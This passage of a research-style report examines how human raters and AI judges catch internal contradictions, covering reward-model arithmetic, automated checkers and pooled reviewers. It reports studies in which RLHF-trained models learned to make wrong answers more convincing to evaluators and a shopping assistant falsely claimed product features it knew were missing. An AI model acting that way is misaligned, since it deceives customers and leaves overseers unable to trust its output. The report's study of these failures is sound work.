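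Voting is a poor way to look for contradictions because it discards any that only one judge finds, whereas pooling the judges' findings keeps them. The pooled findings of the systems in Litvak's test included more errors than the best system caught alone, though someone would have had to read every system's comments.

None of this measures how often people and models miss the same contradictions. The overlap may be only partial, because people tend to accept a wrong word that is close in meaning to the right one, while the small models that checked sums about apples compared digits. A developer can measure the overlap by giving a person and a model the same planted errors and counting the ones both miss.

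A second reviewer also helps only if someone acts on its findings. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore and the judge model that checks its conversations. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automatic check raised no alarm, but people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 defects. Many were conflicts between parts of a conversation, such as an order that included an item the customer had never asked for.

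The judge had detected many such problems. It wrote 125 notes about suspected faults across 220 conversations. But its scoring form covered only the customer's intent, the brand's tone and personalization, so it filed almost all the notes about orders and confirmations under tone. The alarm didn't use these scores and went off only when the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule. Zhang and colleagues therefore blame the system's design more than the judge's ability. They add that no correction can recover the true error rate from a check that never raises an alarm. In the formula above, d and f would both be zero.

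### How a missed contradiction earns a reward

In preference training, the reward model learns from raters' choices, including the mistaken ones. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the clinic's patient numbers. One answer smoothly states that the clinic treated 240 patients: 150 women and 80 men. The other points out that the figures leave ten patients unaccounted for, so it is accurate but less smooth. Raters who notice the conflict choose the accurate answer, and the rest choose the smooth one.

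If raters notice 45 percent of the time, the contradictory answer wins 55 percent of the comparisons. A typical reward model turns this into a difference between the two scores:

score of smooth answer − score of accurate answer = ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45) ≈ 0.2

Training can magnify this small difference. Developers usually add a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the model's original behaviour. If training reaches its theoretical optimum, it multiplies the odds of the smooth but contradictory answer by (0.55 ÷ 0.45)^(1/β). If the model originally wrote both kinds of answer equally often, a β of 0.1 gives odds of about 7.4 to 1, so the model would write the contradictory answer 88 percent of the time, although raters only slightly preferred it.

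Whether preference training makes contradictions more or less common depends on whether raters notice them more than half the time. If raters noticed them 60 percent of the time, the same calculation would give only about 2 percent contradictory answers. Training could therefore remove obvious contradictions while making subtle ones more common.

The calculation also assumes that the contradictory answer reads more smoothly. If both answers read equally well, raters who miss the contradiction have no reason to prefer either, so the accurate answer gets half of their votes and wins 72.5 percent of the comparisons. Missed contradictions would then weaken the training signal, but it would still favor the accurate answer.

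Human raters seem to penalize at least one kind of visible inconsistency. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) analysed people's choices between answers to research questions. A mismatch between an answer's in-text citations and its reference list was associated with a drop of about 10 percentage points in its chance of winning. Raters can spot such a mismatch, like other internal contradictions, without knowing the subject. The analysis doesn't show how many raters noticed the mismatch.

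Raters' working conditions probably make contradictions easier to miss. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that raters under time pressure may judge by superficial features, and that a forced choice hides their uncertainty. A rater who can't tell which set of patient numbers is right still has to pick an answer, and the reward model is trained on that choice as if it were a real preference.

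### Does preference training make errors harder to spot?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how training a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard form of preference training, affects the people who review its output. They used two models with 7 billion parameters, which were small even then.

One model answered questions about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it with either a task-specific reward model or a general one trained on people's votes on a public chatbot site. The other model wrote short programs, and its reward depended on whether they passed the two easiest tests for each problem. The researchers chose this reward because it resembled how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

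Human evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions of each type, without knowing whether the model wrote an answer before or after the training. The 35 people who judged answers to the reading questions had three minutes for each, and the 10 students who judged programs had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Both groups were paid more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Rise in overall approval |
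|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, so approval rose mostly because evaluators accepted more wrong answers. The evaluators put in no less effort. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

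Before training, the model's contradictions helped evaluators notice its wrong answers. In one case, it first defended option A and then defended option B, and the evaluator noticed. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Wen and colleagues give examples of this but don't count how often it happened. The examples fit the calculation. Training removes the contradictions that evaluators easily spot, which may make the wrong answers more convincing.

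Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found serious problems with the reading task (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*). The training software had cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. They estimate that this left the model without enough information to answer 86 to 88 percent of the questions. The reward model did not receive the passage, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right. In their rerun, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

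Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the general reward model with full passages, a newer language model and written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. They tested only this setting and didn't repeat the human evaluation, so it's unknown how many wrong answers people would have accepted. Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design, since real raters don't have time to read everything either. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentions this. They also found cut-off problem descriptions in the programming task, but in only about a third of cases.

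The original study is therefore weak evidence about ordinary preference training, but better evidence about training with a reward that can't check the facts. A reward model without access to the passage can't check whether an argument is true, but it could still find a contradiction within the argument, because both conflicting statements are there. This may be why the trained model's arguments became more consistent without becoming more accurate.

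*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested small Llama models in a similar situation, where the user couldn't check everything the model could. The models played a shopping assistant that could see a table of product features, while the customer could see only the prices. After training for immediate customer satisfaction, one model claimed far more often that a product had the feature the customer wanted. The rate rose from 11.8 to 67.9 percent when the table showed that the feature was missing, and from 20.9 to 84.5 percent when the table had no information about it. A separate test of what the model treated as true suggested that it could still tell whether a claim was true, but that this no longer affected what it claimed.

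The customers could not detect these false claims when they rated the assistant, so the study shows the effect of a detection rate near zero. When a text contradicts itself, however, the rater has all the evidence needed to detect it. Both studies used models that are small and old by current standards, and neither shows how strong the effect is in the training that leading developers use today.

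### Answers that a program can check

Developers can avoid the problem in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and reward only the correct ones. The model then gets no reward when a contradiction leads to a wrong answer, even if nobody notices the contradiction.

Wen and colleagues also rewarded the reading model only for choosing the right option and the programming model only for passing every test. Accuracy improved, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose much less than it had with the other rewards. The reading model's explanations weren't very convincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure, which is better than confident approval when the answer is wrong.

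Models can also replace human raters who lack the necessary skill. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that language models are more reliable than human annotators at comparing answers to mathematics and programming questions, partly because annotators aren't experts in every type of problem.

A program that checks only the final answer can still reward a solution whose steps contradict it. For example, a solution that states "5 + 8 = 16" and then correctly concludes that Jane has 13 apples would earn the full reward. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) points out that such a reward also doesn't distinguish between a model that derives an answer and one that guesses and then checks its guess. The paper suggests, but doesn't test, that this is why models learn to guess.

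Most reports have no final answer to check. A program could add up the clinic's 150 women and 80 men, but only if someone had specified which figures should match. The claim that no patient waited more than four weeks would be harder to check, because the conflicting case is in a sentence about hospital referrals. For text like this, developers still depend on a person or a judge model to find the conflict.

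Judge models could help, because recent ones catch well over half of many kinds of planted error. If they do as well when comparing two answers, training on their judgments would reduce those errors. But GPT-5.5 caught slightly fewer than half of the small changes to equations in research papers. If the altered version also looked neater, a judge with that detection rate would prefer it slightly more often than the correct version.

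## What helps people and models catch more contradictions?

Readers and models often miss a contradiction because they never compare the two statements or do the arithmetic that would reveal it. The most direct remedy is to work through a list of comparisons instead of reading straight through.

### Turning a text into a list of comparisons

The procedure has four steps:

1. Extract every claim and figure, and note what each one refers to.
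2. Group the claims that are about the same thing.
3. Recompute the sums, differences and percentages in code.
4. Compare the remaining claims in each group, two at a time.

The clinic's annual report contains nine claims, which fall into four groups.

| Group | Claims | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 240 in total; 150 women; 80 men | 150 + 80 | 230, not 240 |
| Average wait | 30 days last year; 24 this year; a cut of 25 percent | (30 − 24) ÷ 30 | 20 percent, not 25 |
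| Individual waits | Nobody waited over four weeks; three patients waited six | Compare 28 days with 42 | They conflict |
| Evening sessions | Open through the summer | None | Nothing to compare |

Nine claims make 36 pairs, but only seven of them fall within a group. Grouping also separates claims about the average wait from claims about individual waits, since someone can wait six weeks even when the average is 24 days.

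Statcheck and the GRIM test automate the third step for statistics. Statcheck relies on a standard format to tell which numbers belong together, but ordinary prose has no such format, so a language model has to do the extracting and grouping.

Zubeldia and colleagues built a reviewing system called Skepthical that checks numbers in research papers. Two models from different companies each list the numerical statements that a program could check, and quote the passage that contains each number. The system keeps only the statements that appear on both lists. A third model then reads each quotation, without being shown the number already extracted, and reports the number it contains. If the two numbers match, fixed code does the arithmetic. Another model reads the whole paper for quantities whose values differ between distant passages, and the final report marks that model's findings as not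 checked by code.

These precautions guard against a wrong extraction, which can hide a real contradiction or create a false one. If a model reads "80 men" as "90 men", the clinic's patients add up to 240 and the error is hidden. The drawback is that a statement listed by only one of the two models is left out of the arithmetic.

The table shows how many of the planted numerical errors different systems caught in the two sets of papers.

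| System | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence request for a review | 56% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed instructions | 79% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed instructions and able to run code | 91% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 80% | 91% |
| Skepthical | 80% | 91% |

Skepthical caught no more numerical errors than GPT-5.5 did alone, but people can inspect the calculation behind each finding. Of its objections to clean papers, 2.8 percent were clearly false in astrophysics and 4.0 percent in machine learning, compared with 3.4 to 22.7 percent for single models with detailed instructions. But the researchers used Skepthical's own mathematics module to decide which mathematical objections were false, which may have favoured the system. A full review of a 12-page astrophysics paper, including checks of its mathematics and citations,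 takes about 24 minutes.

### Where the procedure fails

In a long document, the hardest step in checking figures is deciding which ones describe the same thing. A company's annual report can contain thousands of numbers, which make millions of pairs. In *Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking*, Pang, Cao and colleagues (2025) narrow these pairs down in two stages. First, a model turns each number in a table, along with its context, into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a program keeps the pairs with similar embeddings. Second, a larger model judges whether the two numbers in each remaining pair describe the same thing. A simple rule can then compare their values.

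The system took 40.8 seconds per document and scored about 90 percent on F1, which combines the share of true matches found with the share of proposed matches that are correct. This score covers only matching. If the system misses a match, it can't find a contradiction between those two figures, and a false match can cause a false alarm. Imperfect matching can still save a lot of work. Pang and colleagues report that an earlier system with cruder grouping rules cut auditors' hours by 52 to 68 percent.

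A number can also match its source but be used for the wrong thing, as when a sentence about this year gives last year's average wait of 30 days. *NumTrace* (2026), a test of AI agents that answer questions about company filings, therefore checks separately whether a figure's digits match the source and whether the figure refers to what the claim says it does.

Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026), in *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, tested what happens when a model has to work out the comparisons itself. In their invented scenario, 12 laboratories had repeated some of one another's experiments, and a copying accident had reversed some laboratories' results, turning increases into decreases. The model had to work out which laboratories were affected. The best answer satisfied 23 of the 24 constraints from the evidence, while the second-best satisfied 22 but better matched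 what a biologist would expect.

| How the model received the evidence | GPT-5.6 Sol found the best answer | Claude Opus 5 found the best answer |
|---|---|---|
| As a list of comparisons | 90% | 96% |
| As laboratory reports in prose | 65% | 27% |
| In prose, with a request to formalize it first | 88% | 44% |
| The same, plus a statement that two laboratories ran each experiment | 85% | 92% |

Both models could usually solve the problem once someone had set out the comparisons. When the comparisons were left in prose, Claude Opus 5 mostly chose the runner-up. Its success rate rose from 27 to 79 percent when the researchers changed the reports so that biology no longer favoured either answer. Its mistakes resemble those of readers who trust their overall interpretation of a text more than the sentence they are reading. The test had only 48 artificial cases, but it supports writing out the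 comparisons before judging them.

Recomputation can also raise false alarms when part of a sum is missing. American companies' filings show in machine-readable form which lines add up to which total. *Reclassified to Conform* (2026) recomputed 104,408 of these totals, and 87.7 percent matched exactly. A program that reported every mismatch would have raised about 12,800 alarms. In most of these, one of the parts had no number for the period. When every part had a number, 98.7 percent of the totals added up. The mismatch in the clinic's patient total would likewise be a false alarm if the extraction missed ten children mentioned on a later page.

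The procedure can't find omissions, because a missing statement is never listed. Litvak points to earlier research in which models struggled to identify what someone had deleted from a document, even when they also had the original. To find an omission, a reviewer needs a checklist of what that kind of text should contain.

### Tools that point to the place

People are fairly good at judging whether two passages conflict when they can see both. CLAIRE, a Stanford University system described in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, tries to find the second passage for them. It looks for conflicts between Wikipedia articles, not within one text.

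CLAIRE splits an article into individual facts. For each fact, a language model searches Wikipedia and uses the results to choose its next search. It can also look up a technical term or check whether two people with similar names are the same person. The model then scores the fact from 0 (consistent) to 1 (inconsistent). A browser extension highlights doubtful facts and shows the conflicting passages, and the editor decides whether the conflict is real.

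Eight experienced editors each spent 30 minutes looking for inconsistencies in one article with CLAIRE, and 30 minutes on another without it but with access to search engines and chatbots. They reported 64.7 percent more inconsistencies with CLAIRE. This is a rough estimate, because the study was small and the researchers chose articles they knew contained several inconsistencies. The figure also counts every inconsistency the editors reported, correct or not, so it doesn't show whether false alarms increased.

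CLAIRE's warnings are often wrong. In a random sample of 700 facts, it flagged 44, and people confirmed 23. In a harder test, it gave an inconsistent fact a higher score than a consistent one about 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A simpler system that searched once and then judged the results did so 73 percent of the time. Both systems used GPT-4o, which was released in 2024, so a current model might do better.

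Many of CLAIRE's false alarms came from confusing people who shared a name, comparing figures from different years or treating rounded numbers as conflicts. Paid annotators who used CLAIRE's findings to build a test set spent an average of 6.5 minutes on each fact. At that rate, checking the 44 flagged facts would take nearly five hours, or about 12 minutes for each real inconsistency. One editor was impressed to see 126 inconsistencies at a glance, but another was annoyed every time the tool was wrong.

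A tool that checks a single document for contradictions has to quote the right sentence, or the reader must search for the conflict. Tan and colleagues tried to make models better at this with a method called redact-and-retry. The model quotes apparently contradictory sentences, a program deletes them, and the model checks the remaining text. These steps repeat until the model finds nothing more. The model is then prompted to pick out the truly inconsistent sentences from all those it quoted.

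With the method, GPT-4o quoted the planted sentence in 57.1 percent of contradictory documents, up from 53.6 percent, but it needed about four requests per document instead of one. The method didn't reduce false alarms, because the first answer still determined the verdict. Without the final request, the model quoted the planted sentence in 63.4 percent of the contradictory documents, but quoted about six sentences per document instead of two.

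Deleting sentences may limit how well the method works. If the model quotes only "No patient waited more than four weeks" and the program deletes it, the sentence about the three patients no longer conflicts with anything.

Models catch more contradictions when they are told where to look than when they are only asked to check. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *When Figures Disagree with Text*, gave six models 31 papers in which peer reviewers had found a conflict between the text and a figure or table. In ordinary reviews, the models identified the conflict 4.3 percent of the time. When the researchers named the figure, without saying that anything was wrong with it, the rate rose to 20.4 percent. Drawing a border around the figure made no clear difference. These rates are probably too high, because two people who checked a sample of similar reviews confirmed only 10 of the 19 apparent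 successes they could judge.

Someone still has to know which figure to name. When the models themselves chose three figures to check, they included the right one in 34 percent of cases and identified only 4.8 percent of the conflicts. The researchers had told them to choose the figures most central to the paper's claims, which aren't necessarily the ones most likely to contain an error.

### Model-written critiques

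OpenAI tested whether a model could help the people who rate AI output by pointing out errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to critique computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then rated critiques of it. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than contractors who reviewed the code by hand, typically for about 50 minutes.

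It also invented more problems than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs and contained more false ones. McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable by generating several critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of:

reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticized

A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but raise more false alarms. The researchers didn't know which setting would be best for training. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone. They reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did, but more than contractors who worked without help.

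The researchers also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which contained no code. When people used CriticGPT's critiques to review the answers it had objected to, they lowered the rating substantially in 24 percent of cases. Without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly poor rating only 6 percent of the time. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the first group contained only answers that CriticGPT had objected to. The researchers never tested whether the better ratings would produce a better model.

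CriticGPT is long out of date, and developers have built similar tools for whole documents. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at the AI conference AAAI-26, where a system that could run code and search the web wrote all its reviews in less than a day. The system caught significantly more planted errors than the underlying model alone. In a survey with 5,834 responses, people preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several points, including technical accuracy, but the survey couldn't measure how many errors the reviews missed.

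Catching more problems still tends to bring more false alarms. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of 20 computer architecture papers. The AI reviews included most of the human reviewers' concerns, but on papers where they matched more of those concerns, they also tended to raise more false alarms. The study counted any AI comment that matched no human concern as a false alarm, so some of these comments may have been correct.

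### Pooling different reviewers

A second reviewer is useful if it catches what the first one misses. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a human expert found 13 contradictions in cancer research papers. GPT-5 found only one of these, but it found five that the expert had missed. Together they found 18, so scoring GPT-5 only against the expert's list would understate its contribution. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), one scientist noted that only one of the reviewers had questioned a paper that described a device as both lacking a protective layer and sealed in one.

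Combining different systems may catch more errors than running the same model again. Litvak ran each general-purpose model on the papers three times, and the repeat runs found no additional errors. Pooling results from different systems raised the total well above the best single result. The commercial tool Refine.ink caught only 57 of the 100 errors, but it caught more of the errors the best model missed than any other system did. It cost about $8.77 per error caught, compared with about four cents for GPT-5.5.

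Combining models from different companies doesn't always help. Skepthical uses models from three companies, but it caught 77 percent of all planted errors in the machine learning papers, while GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 81 percent. That difference could be due to chance. Skepthical did better on the astrophysics papers, largely because it opened the cited papers.

Pooling reviewers' verdicts also adds up their false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 documents contain a contradiction, and three reviewers, whose mistakes are independent, each catch 60 percent of those documents and wrongly flag 10 percent of the clean ones. The results then depend on the rule for combining their verdicts.

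| Flag a document if | Contradictory documents caught (of 50) | Clean documents flagged (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| One particular reviewer objects | 30 | 95 |
| Any of the three objects | 47 | 257 |
| At least two object | 32 | 27 |

Real reviewers share some of their mistakes, which makes pooling catch fewer contradictions and makes agreement a weaker safeguard against false alarms.

The best rule for combining reviewers' findings depends on how long it takes to dismiss a false alarm. Code can check a disputed sum immediately, and if a reviewer quotes both conflicting statements, a person only has to compare two sentences. When checking is this quick, it makes sense to pool every finding and then confirm each one. If each alarm takes several minutes to check, as CLAIRE's do, requiring reviewers to agree may be better.

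### Instructions, warnings and interfaces

Telling people or models to look for contradictions is easy, but a general instruction often helps little, as with Baker and Anderson's students. In the test with figures, asking models to check for contradictions raised their success rate only from 4.3 to 7.0 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

People and models tend to catch more contradictions when they are told what to check, as with the warning to readers of the Ronald Reagan passage and Alharbi's verification prompt. Zubeldia and colleagues compared a one-sentence request for a review with 978 lines of instructions that included specific checks. The longer instructions raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection rate for all kinds of error from 12 to 37 percent in astrophysics and from 11 to 51 percent in machine learning. GPT-5.5 improved from 64 to 81 percent in machine learning but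 hardly at all in astrophysics. The length itself may not matter much, since GPT-5.5 caught more errors in astrophysics and fewer in machine learning with a shorter version.

Instructions can also affect whether a model uses its tools. Claude Opus 4.7 could run code, but it wrote no programs for the astrophysics papers when given the one-sentence request. It wrote 21 when given the detailed instructions. If a model is able to correct itself but doesn't usually do so, a single word such as "Wait" can be enough to prompt a correction.

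More specific instructions can raise the false-alarm rate. With the detailed instructions, a larger share of each of the three models' objections to the machine learning papers was false. GPT-5.5's false objections fell from 12 to 9, but its total objections fell by a larger proportion, from 131 to 69. Someone who has to check every objection would therefore have less work with the detailed instructions. The warning about cancer patients' false beliefs also caused more false alarms.

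Changes to an interface need the same scrutiny, because the checklist that Grunde-McLaughlin's team tested made people more confident in wrong answers without helping them catch more of them. Seven of the eight editors who tried CLAIRE also reported more confidence in identifying inconsistencies, but this doesn't show that their judgments were more accurate.
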